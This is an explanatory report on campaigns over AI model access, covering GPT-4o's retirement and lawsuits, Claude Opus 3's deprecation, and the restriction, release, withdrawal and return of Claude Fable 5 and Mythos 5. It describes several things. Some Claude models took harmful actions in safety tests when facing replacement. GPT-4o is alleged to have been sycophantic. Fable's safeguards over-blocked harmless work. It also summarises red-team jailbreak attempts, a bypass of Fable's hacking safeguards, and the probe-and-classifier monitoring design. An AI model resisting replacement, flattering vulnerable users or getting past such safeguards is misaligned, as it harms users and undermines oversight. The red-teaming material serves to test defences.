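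Campaigners also surveyed 604 people. Among those who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid, 79% said rerouting had made it harder or impossible to use. This is a reason to take the harm to disabled users seriously, but it is weak evidence of how common the harm was, because a survey run by a campaign mostly reaches its supporters.

In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested whether OpenAI's newer models were less empathetic than GPT-4o. They put three models through 14 scripted emotional conversations, five times each, and had an AI system score the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. GPT-4o averaged 8.73 for empathy and GPT-5-mini 8.83, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. In one conversation, where a minor disclosed self-harm,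 GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

Users may still have noticed a real change. Almost all the empathy scores were near the top of the scale, which left little room for differences, and an AI judge may miss what a person notices after a year of daily conversation. The test also used a small model through the API, whereas ChatGPT subscribers were comparing GPT-4o with larger ones. The findings on crises are more troubling for the campaign, because they suggest that a model can seem caring and still miss signs of danger.

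### The lawsuits

The parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, two weeks after GPT-4o's return, alleging that the model had features designed to foster psychological dependency. Seven more suits followed on 6 November, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese register of AI incidents. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI cut months of safety testing to one week to launch a day before Google's competing model.

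By June 2026 at least 18 related cases had joined a coordinated proceeding in California, and Florida had become the first US state to sue. OpenAI has since cited the model's retirement in its defence, responding to another family's lawsuit over a fatal overdose by saying that the conversations "took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available" (Engadget, *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*). But retiring GPT-4o did not end the litigation. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) describes a case about conversations between January and April 2026, which continued well after GPT-4o was removed from ChatGPT.

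### Why the outcome changed

GPT-4o's low usage by 2026 is the explanation that best fits the evidence. In August 2025 it was the default model for most ChatGPT users. Altman disclosed on 10 August that, before GPT-5, fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of Plus users chose a reasoning model on a given day. Willison took this as a sign of how few people had ever used the menu to switch away from GPT-4o. Removing it therefore disrupted a service that, by Platformer's count, had 700 million weekly users. When OpenAI removed it again six months later, only a small minority of users still selected it.

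Users lost GPT-4o in 2026 even though Wu found more #keep4o posts around the February retirement than at the August peak. The volume of posts therefore does not seem to explain the different outcomes. OpenAI had said it would watch usage, which post counts may not reflect, since each account in Wu's data had posted about ten times on average.

Campaigners call the 0.1% figure manufactured, with some justification. They say OpenAI divided by about 800 million users, most of whom were on free accounts and could not select GPT-4o. On that assumption, 0.1% would still be 800,000 people, more than 30 times the number who signed the petition. OpenAI's announcement gave no figure for paying subscribers, which would have been fairer. The February petition for open weights added that ChatGPT kept moving people to GPT-5, so they had to switch back by hand. Altman's August numbers support this objection,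 since they suggest that most people stay with whatever model a company gives them. OpenAI had promised to let usage decide, but it controlled the default model, the rerouting and who could choose GPT-4o. Even so, a fairer count would probably have shown that only a minority used GPT-4o.

Better substitutes also helped OpenAI, though mainly with people who were not campaigning. In August the alternative to GPT-4o was a day-old model with a broken switch, and many users complained about faults that OpenAI could fix. By February those users had seen six months of improvements. The people still protesting were disproportionately those who would accept no substitute, and the option to adjust a model's warmth did not win them over.

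The evidence that OpenAI retired GPT-4o to cut costs is weaker. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* argued that every extra model requires more support, testing, safety monitoring and computing capacity. OpenAI said only that retirement let it concentrate on the models most people use. It was still running GPT-4o for API customers, so it can't have saved the full cost of maintaining the model.

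It is hard to say how much the lawsuits mattered, but they probably made OpenAI less willing to compromise without being the reason it wanted to retire GPT-4o. OpenAI had first tried to remove the model before any of the suits described above. In February it also retired GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which were not central to the litigation, and it kept selling GPT-4o to developers. But OpenAI had begun describing lower emotional reliance as an advantage of GPT-5 over GPT-4o in August 2025, and the suits gave it a strong reason not to make an exception for the most attached users, who were the most likely to ask for one.

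They also made open weights an especially unlikely concession, because OpenAI would have given up all control over a model that families were blaming for deaths. Most campaigners weren't asking for open weights either. In Wu's study, only 3.5% of the posts with a demand asked for long-term preservation or independent use, compared with 42% for restored or continued access. The petition for open weights had 472 signatures in October.

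### Anthropic and Claude Opus 3

Anthropic retired a well-liked model in the same winter but left its users a way to reach it. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), published on 4 November, Anthropic acknowledged that retiring a model has costs even when the new one is better. It promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them. This already matches the July coalition's fallback request to OpenAI, a promise not to delete GPT-4o, but storing weights does not let anyone use them.

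Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, on 5 January 2026. All paying subscribers to Claude's website could still use it afterwards, and developers could request API access. Anthropic said in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it meant to grant these requests liberally. It also gave Opus 3 a newsletter because the model had expressed a wish to share its reflections. The Decoder described this as an exception to the company's normal practice, in which the public loses access and Anthropic keeps the weights.

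OpenAI could have considered offering GPT-4o on request as a compromise. Requiring people to apply would have limited the cost and allowed some checks on who was asking. But OpenAI's position was harder because it was defending GPT-4o in court and some of the most eager applicants might also have been the most vulnerable.

The Opus 3 case is not clearly a victory for public pressure either. Anthropic mentioned users who value particular models, but it also gave reasons that had not come from any petition. Researchers lose the chance to study old models when they are retired, and the models themselves might have interests that matter. In safety tests, some Claude models had also taken harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Anthropic still retires models to free capacity for new ones. On its current policy page, *Model deprecations*, it says it hopes to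 make past models public again "at some point".

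## Did pressure open Claude Mythos to the public?

Public pressure probably did not open Claude Mythos to the public. Anthropic had said from the start that it wanted to release models of this class once it had strong enough safeguards, and when it released a version in June 2026, it withheld the hacking ability that had led it to restrict the model. Anthropic had at first planned to limit Fable's help with AI research without telling users, but pressure made it notify them whenever it did so. Pressure may also have helped the European Union get access.

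### From about 50 partners to about 200

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos on 24 February 2026. Outsiders learned of the model in March through a data leak, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

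This programme, called Project Glasswing, let partners use the model only for cybersecurity, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

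Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the test results published with the model, states in a footnote that the decision to restrict it did not stem from the company's safety framework. Campaigners therefore had no published threshold to hold Anthropic to. But in April Anthropic said that it eventually wanted all its users to have models as capable as Mythos, and that it would first need safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these safeguards first on a less capable Opus model.

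The US government pushed both to widen access to Mythos and to limit it. On 17 April Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met White House officials while the administration was seeking wider access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). By the end of the month the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give access to about 70 more companies, which would have brought the total to about 120. It cited security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos access* (2026) reports that the two sides were only beginning to repair relations after Anthropic had refused to let the military use its software unconditionally.

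On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, twice as many as in the plan the White House had opposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company worked with the government for several weeks beforehand, so either the officials changed their minds or Anthropic met their concerns. Pressure for restriction may have delayed the expansion by some weeks, but did not reduce its size.

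### The European Union's request

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had early access to Mythos, but no EU institution did. In May, The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* quoted Paul Timmers, a former European Commission official, who warned that selective distribution creates a bottleneck and could weaken Europe's control over its own technology. Meanwhile, OpenAI was offering the Commission its own model for finding software flaws. LaCasse wrote in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that competitors were positioning themselves as alternatives while the EU pressed Anthropic.

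At the end of May, Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to ask for access, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Within days, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Glasswing, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June.

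ENISA still could not use the model. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported that the EU first had to set up a secure way to use it. The EU and Anthropic also had to agree on how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The US order that shut down both new models in June probably added to the delay. The Commission did not confirm until September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. By then Anthropic had a newer version, 5.1, which ENISA did not have, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

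Pressure probably helped. Anthropic made its offer within days of a direct request, while a rival was offering the same institution a substitute. But Anthropic was about to announce an expansion to more than 15 countries, and may already have been considering ENISA. The Commission is also a regulator whose goodwill Anthropic needs, so ordinary users could not expect the same response.

### What the public received on 9 June

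Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together. They are the same model, but Mythos 5 has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Existing Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, and everyone else got Fable 5.

Anthropic screens Fable's conversations for hacking in two stages. A probe checks all traffic by reading the model's internal activity. If it flags a conversation, a second language model examines the conversation along with the probe's result and decides whether to block it. When a conversation is blocked on Claude's website or apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Developers using the API get a refusal with a reason, and can choose to have Opus answer automatically.

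Other classifiers cover distillation, biology and chemistry. At launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus because it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of bioweapons questions was enough.

The public therefore did not get the ability that had made Anthropic restrict Mythos. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts to exploit flaws in part of the Chrome browser, though only after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic concluded that Fable gave hackers no more help than Opus 4.8, which was already public.

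That conclusion depends on how hard the safeguards are to evade. Before the launch, Anthropic had red-teamers, people who attack a system in order to find its weaknesses, look for jailbreaks, or ways past the safeguards. The greatest worry was a universal jailbreak, which would unlock most or all of the blocked hacking tasks at once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two new models reports these results, among others:

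| Who attacked | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a public contest with rewards | Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable's | About 100,000 attempts and two successes, each on a single, simpler task |
| Vetted participants in a private contest | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions and no success |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks |
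| Trajectory Labs, an outside tester | Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable's | Exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser, after five days spent adapting an earlier attack |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | Got answers to single hacking questions within hours, and sometimes several steps of a longer attack after about two more days |

Nobody found a universal jailbreak before the launch, but the tests had gaps. Most of the contest attempts were against Opus rather than Fable. Unlike real attackers, contestants also could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block. The British result is the most worrying, because the institute was still improving its attack when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic expected its safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and the institute had only had about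 that much time.

### The complaints and Anthropic's replies

Some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. In April, Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported that cybersecurity experts took the model's abilities seriously, but that some doubted the most alarming claims. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* expressed sympathy for cynics who regard the company's warnings as marketing, because Anthropic released a version of Mythos in June, two months after calling it too dangerous for the public.

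The quick release is weaker evidence that the warning was exaggerated than it seems, because Fable blocks the dangerous abilities. Outside tests also support a moderate version of the warning. In the UK institute's simulation of an attack on a company's network, Mythos 5 completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, as Mythos Preview had. The institute judged both models capable of attacking small, weakly protected business networks once they were inside. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and Mythos 5 failed to complete a similar attack on an industrial control system. Willison (2026), an independent observer, also wrote that restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers sounded necessary to him.

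Others objected that Anthropic was favouring large companies. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Mythos Safeguards Stoke Fears of a ‘Permanent Underclass’* reported that some people saw Glasswing as an early sign of a future in which only very wealthy organisations get the best models. Anthropic did offer free credits and let open-source maintainers apply, and its June expansion added more organisations from power, water and healthcare. It also acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools. But according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), it declined to name the 150 new groups, so outsiders could not check how far the programme had moved beyond big business. In October Anthropic moved to access tiers for which security teams can apply.

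The fear of a "permanent underclass" was mostly about price. Fable cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, and the separate charges for subscribers were to begin on 23 June. One person on X wrote that the permanent underclass now had a start date. A subscriber paying $200 a month complained of using about 2% of the plan's allowance every minute. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that a more capable model could lower the overall cost of a task. That may well be true for a company that would otherwise pay staff to do the work, but it doesn't help people who can't afford the bill.

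The safeguards also blocked a lot of harmless work. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that on the day after the launch, Fable handed the question "What is protein?" over to Opus, though the question soon got a normal answer. Even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". The safeguards also made it harder for outsiders to test the model. In one comparison, Fable scored 22%, just behind the 24% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* argues that such a score cannot measure the model's ability, because the safeguards affect it and Anthropic can change them at any time.

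Anthropic replied that it had chosen to release Fable sooner with overly cautious safeguards, and promised to narrow them. This seems reasonable, since people whose work the safeguards did not affect got the model earlier. Biologists benefited much less, and had to wait for better classifiers or for a place in a planned programme for selected researchers.

### The hidden limit on AI research

Anthropic's clearest concession concerned a limit on Fable's help with frontier LLM development, meaning work such as building the systems that train the most advanced language models. Anthropic disclosed the limit on page 13 of the 319-page system card. Users who asked about hacking or biology could see that Opus had taken over, but when they asked about frontier LLM development, Fable would keep answering and Anthropic would weaken the answers without telling them. Its methods included changing the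 user's prompt and steering the model's internal activity, according to the passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the passage. Critics were attacking the policy on social media within hours of the launch. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) found that they included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said this "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's own project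 to build an AI scientist, worried about the policy's effect on researchers who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

Late on Wednesday, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limit visible. Opus would now answer the affected requests, with a notice each time, and developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said that hiding the limit had let it launch sooner and interfere with fewer harmless requests. It explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can test what gets past it, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower. Anthropic now called its choice "the wrong tradeoff".

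Pressure almost certainly caused the change. Anthropic defended the hidden limit in writing on Tuesday and dropped it on Wednesday, and nothing else happened in between that would explain the reversal.

But Anthropic kept the restriction, although Willison had wanted it to stop refusing this kind of work altogether. Anthropic also warned that the visible version would catch more harmless requests by mistake, so some users may have received less help than before. In the discussion of *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, one user reported being moved to Opus while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The user did know about the switch, though, and could take the question to another company's model.

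The critics got Anthropic to give up secrecy because a visible block could still serve its main aim, which was to avoid helping other developers build equally powerful systems that might have weaker safeguards. Anthropic also already had a working system for handing requests to Opus.

The remaining restriction is harder to assess because it also protects Anthropic's business. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* considers it legitimate even if the motive is partly competitive. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's. He thought AI would keep advancing and power would become more concentrated. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic has argued that the world should have the option of slowing AI development, but it would not pause alone because it fears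 that less careful developers would catch up. This position is coherent but doesn't answer Howard's objection. Unless developers agree to slow down together, the restriction gives Anthropic an advantage, and others have to trust it to use that advantage well.

### Why Anthropic released Fable when it did

Penn told Nolan that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". Much of the evidence supports this. Anthropic had set the condition in April, before it could have known how people would react to Glasswing. It then added cybersecurity safeguards to its Opus models first, as it had announced. Its automated attacker completed 73% of the test tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable. Anthropic also withheld the unprotected model, although many security teams wanted it.

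Anthropic's statement of 2 June, a week before the launch, is hard to reconcile with that account. It said that releasing these abilities to everyone would take highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet developed. On 9 June it said its safeguards were robust enough. A company can't build and test such a system in a week, and the public contest had received its 100,000 attempts by 5 June. Perhaps the earlier statement was out of date or overcautious. Or perhaps Anthropic had hoped to make its strong safeguards precise as well, but decided to launch while they were still crude.

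Better safeguards explain why Anthropic could release Fable, but they are a weaker explanation for why it did so that week. Anthropic launched it while the British institute was still making progress on a jailbreak, and said it had accepted broad blocking to release it sooner, so it had some reason to value speed.

Public complaints are the least likely reason for the release. People resented Glasswing, but they do not seem to have organised a campaign for general release like the one GPT-4o's users ran to get their model back. The loudest complaints about Fable came after the launch. Demand from paying customers is a more likely reason, and Anthropic expected it to be very high.

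Competition probably mattered more, though Anthropic was not in immediate danger of falling behind. OpenAI had launched a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for vetted users on 23 April, but The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* described it as less capable than Mythos. On a general index of model ability, Fable's closest competitor was Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, four points behind, according to *Behold Mythos!*. But Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. This was a reason to release Fable while Anthropic was still ahead, but it doesn't explain why the company chose early June over, say, August.

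The commercial motive fits the launch date better. Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week before the launch, after raising $65 billion at a valuation close to $1 trillion, as RTTNews' *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries* reported. A popular new product would help attract investors. But the timing is weak evidence, because companies prepare share sales and train models over many months, and a growing AI company usually has some large deal under way.

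Computing capacity may also have affected the timing. Gizmodo suggested that it mattered at least as much as safety in Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos. The prices are consistent with that explanation. After their free credits, Glasswing partners were to pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 for every million it wrote. For both Fable and Mythos 5, those prices were $10 and $50. If the new model also needed that much less computing, Anthropic could offer it widely in June when it could not have done so in April, whatever the state of its safeguards. But companies don't set prices by running costs alone, so the lower prices are only weak evidence of this. Even in June, Anthropic had too little capacity to promise Fable to subscribers for more than two weeks.

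The most plausible account is that Anthropic would not have released Fable without the new safeguards, and that commercial interest made it launch as soon as it thought they were good enough. Anthropic alone decided what counted as good enough. Its safety framework did not require the April restriction, and the company placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two published tiers of cybersecurity risk, so the extra safeguards were also its own choice. Outsiders could not compare the test results with a standard set in advance.

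Researchers could test this account against Anthropic's internal records. If managers wrote down a maximum success rate for attackers before the tests and waited to launch until Fable met it, that would strongly support Penn's explanation. If they fixed the launch date first and then judged the results available by then, commercial interest would look more important. Forecasts of computing capacity from April and June would show whether Anthropic could have served the public any earlier. Showing that public complaints mattered would require evidence that they caused a planned date to move.

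Without those records, outsiders can compare several launches. If Anthropic delays a model that fails its tests even after a rival has released something better, its explanation will become more believable. Repeated releases just after rivals' launches or just before Anthropic raises money, regardless of test results, would instead support the commercial explanation.

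## What can campaigners achieve when a government imposes the restriction?

Campaigners probably had little to do with the return of Claude Fable 5, which the US government made Anthropic withdraw in June 2026. They demanded the model back and it returned within three weeks, but Anthropic negotiated the return in private. Fable came back with safeguards that blocked more harmless work than before.

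### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House that people could get around the model's safeguards. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. When Anthropic did not, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent it an order at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June.

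Lutnick used export controls, which normally require a company to get a licence before it sends sensitive goods or technology abroad. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. This was a new use of the law. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. The firm saw some factual basis for the government's fear that foreign military intelligence might use the models, but found no precedent for a rule that covered all foreign nationals.

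Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, who could in principle have kept them. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A restriction on one group can therefore end everyone's access if the developer can't tell who belongs to that group. Anthropic's other models kept working, as did Mythos Preview, the version from April, for some of the roughly 200 organisations that had it. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos among those that kept access, while the order shut out the EU's ENISA.

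The bypass seems to have been minor. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk beyond those that public models already posed.

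### The campaign for Fable

On 13 June someone started a Change.org petition, *Restore public access to Claude Fable 5*, asking the government to disclose the technical basis for the order, apply the same standard to every developer, and restore both models. By 23 June it had 49 signatures, compared with more than 20,000 for the main petition to save GPT-4o. Fable's users had only three days to get attached to it, whereas many of GPT-4o's users had used it for over a year. Fable's users may also have expected Anthropic to argue on their behalf.

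The Free Fable protest was small too. The event's registration page, Luma's *Free Fable Protest*, lists 34 attendees, though some may have registered without going. The protesters met outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, but the organiser asked them to focus on the federal decision.

Security professionals had more standing with officials. On 14 June a group led by Stamos published an open letter to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Its signatures soon rose from 54 to 126, including at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the bypass only let people review code for weaknesses, as defenders must. They wanted the government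 to let Fable return and to commit to "an open, scientific and transparent process" for judging AI risks, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* reported.

One customer, Legion, sued the US government on 23 June. Legion is an American company that makes software for lawyers, and it employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It argued, among other things, that the Commerce Department had exceeded its legal powers. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had withdrawn the case, so no court ruled on that argument.

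### What moved officials

The models came back in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General release | Selected partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | More than 100 US institutions |
| 1 July | General release | US institutions, with other partners to follow |

The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic moves toward deal with U.S. to lift curbs on AI models* (2026) reports that officials had told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, met Lutnick during the talks, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed in the background to reduce friction. Lutnick cited "significant progress" and "appropriate safeguards" in the 26 June letter that released Mythos 5, which is quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*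 (2026).

The safeguards are the best evidence that the open letter did not persuade the government. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The signatories had argued that the technique was harmless and useful to defenders. If officials had accepted that, they would have had no reason to wait for a fix. Officials may have privately come to agree and wanted a fix so they could back down without admitting a mistake, but nobody involved has said so.

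Competition with China may have helped. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* reports that investors warned the ban was giving Chinese developers time to catch up. Stamos's group had made a similar argument, and Lutnick said on 30 June that approving Fable would strengthen American leadership in AI. Officials say that about most AI decisions, though, so his statement reveals little about this one.

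The lawsuit may also have helped. It was filed three days before the government released Mythos 5, and the Commerce Department may not have wanted to defend a new legal theory in court. But the government had been talking with Anthropic daily since the order, and the first concession did not help Legion, which had lost access to Fable.

Campaigners got Fable back but not the open process they asked for. Mint's *Why America's AI policy mustn’t be opaque* objects that the terms of the agreement remain largely unknown. Anthropic did publish a list of commitments, including giving officials earlier access to its most advanced models, lending them technical staff, and supplying computing power for government research. It also kept coordinating with the government over which other partners should get Mythos 5, even after the export controls ended.

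### The GPT-5.6 preview

The petition's demand for equal treatment was partly met, but probably not in the way its signers wanted, because the government also sought limits on an OpenAI model. On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, whose strongest version is called Sol, and gave only about 20 customers access because the government had asked for a limited preview. Two White House offices made the request, and Lutnick pressed Sam Altman to get other agencies' agreement even for the limited preview, according to the news outlet SAN (2026). SAN also quotes a Guardian report that the government was "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI described the procedure more mildly in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), saying that it shared names and the government gave feedback.

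OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), argues that this kind of process "keeps the best tools from users" and should not become the "long-term default". Sol had not reached the critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own safety framework. OpenAI nevertheless accepted the preview as the quickest route to a wider release. It had good reason to take the government's request seriously, because officials had shut down its main competitor's best models two weeks earlier, after that company declined a voluntary request.

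Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, also objected, complaining that political appointees were choosing who got access with "No law. No process. No oversight." John Coleman of FIRE, a free-speech group, called it a "power grab", as quoted in Combs (2026), *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began and after the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had done more tests. OpenAI had predicted a wider release "in the coming weeks" from the start, so there is no reason to think that the critics brought the date forward.

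### The executive order and the list of trusted partners

Both cases arose while officials were still designing a review process. President Trump had ordered it on 2 June, in an executive order published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The process works roughly as follows:

1. Officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems.
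2. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure such as power and banking.

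All this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. Companies had some influence on the terms. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a draft in May allowed the government up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google later commented jointly on a draft of the detailed framework. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that they persuaded the White House not to interfere with A/B testing, in which a company compares versions of a model during development.

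Over the summer, it became less clear how voluntary the system was. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official replied that the government does not approve releases. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) reported that partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, now needed government approval. The reports and the official's denial could both be true, because a company can be legally free to release a model to everyone while officials control who gets it early. But after June, developers had reason to doubt that they could safely refuse.

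The government finished the framework by early August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details, and that it was unclear who could become a trusted partner or whether foreign governments would qualify. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right was campaigning for publication. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argued that the secrecy favoured large companies, which had seen the rules, over open-source developers, most of whom had not. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted partner programme as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, though outsiders did not understand the list.

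### How the target changes

GPT-4o's users could threaten to cancel their subscriptions because the company they paid, OpenAI, had removed the model. Fable's users could not put pressure on Lutnick this way, since cancelling would have hurt only a company that already wanted to give them the model back.

The developer's support helped campaigners less than they might have hoped. Anthropic obeyed the order but publicly disagreed with it on the first day, and called for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The petition repeated those words almost exactly, so officials learned little from it that they had not already heard from the company. Anthropic also had interests of its own, since it needed those officials' cooperation. When reporters asked about Legion's lawsuit, it pointed to an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration",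 according to The Next Web (2026). Users had no say in the extra blocking that came with the settlement.

Individuals had nowhere to apply for access. Lutnick's letter of 26 June attached a list of approved institutions and covered their foreign employees, so a Canadian employee of a listed company could use Mythos 5 but an independent American researcher could not. The executive order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Roytburg and Nolan report that critics complained the system had no published criteria or appeals. Security teams can now apply directly to Anthropic, but an application can succeed only if officials leave the decision to the company.

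Lawsuits are a stronger but slower form of pressure. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program, and a judge ruled that computer code is speech. SAN credits the ruling with pushing President Clinton to relax the rules in November 1996. Legion made a narrower argument about export law, and the government lifted its order before a judge could consider the argument. The Commerce Department could therefore issue a similar order again.

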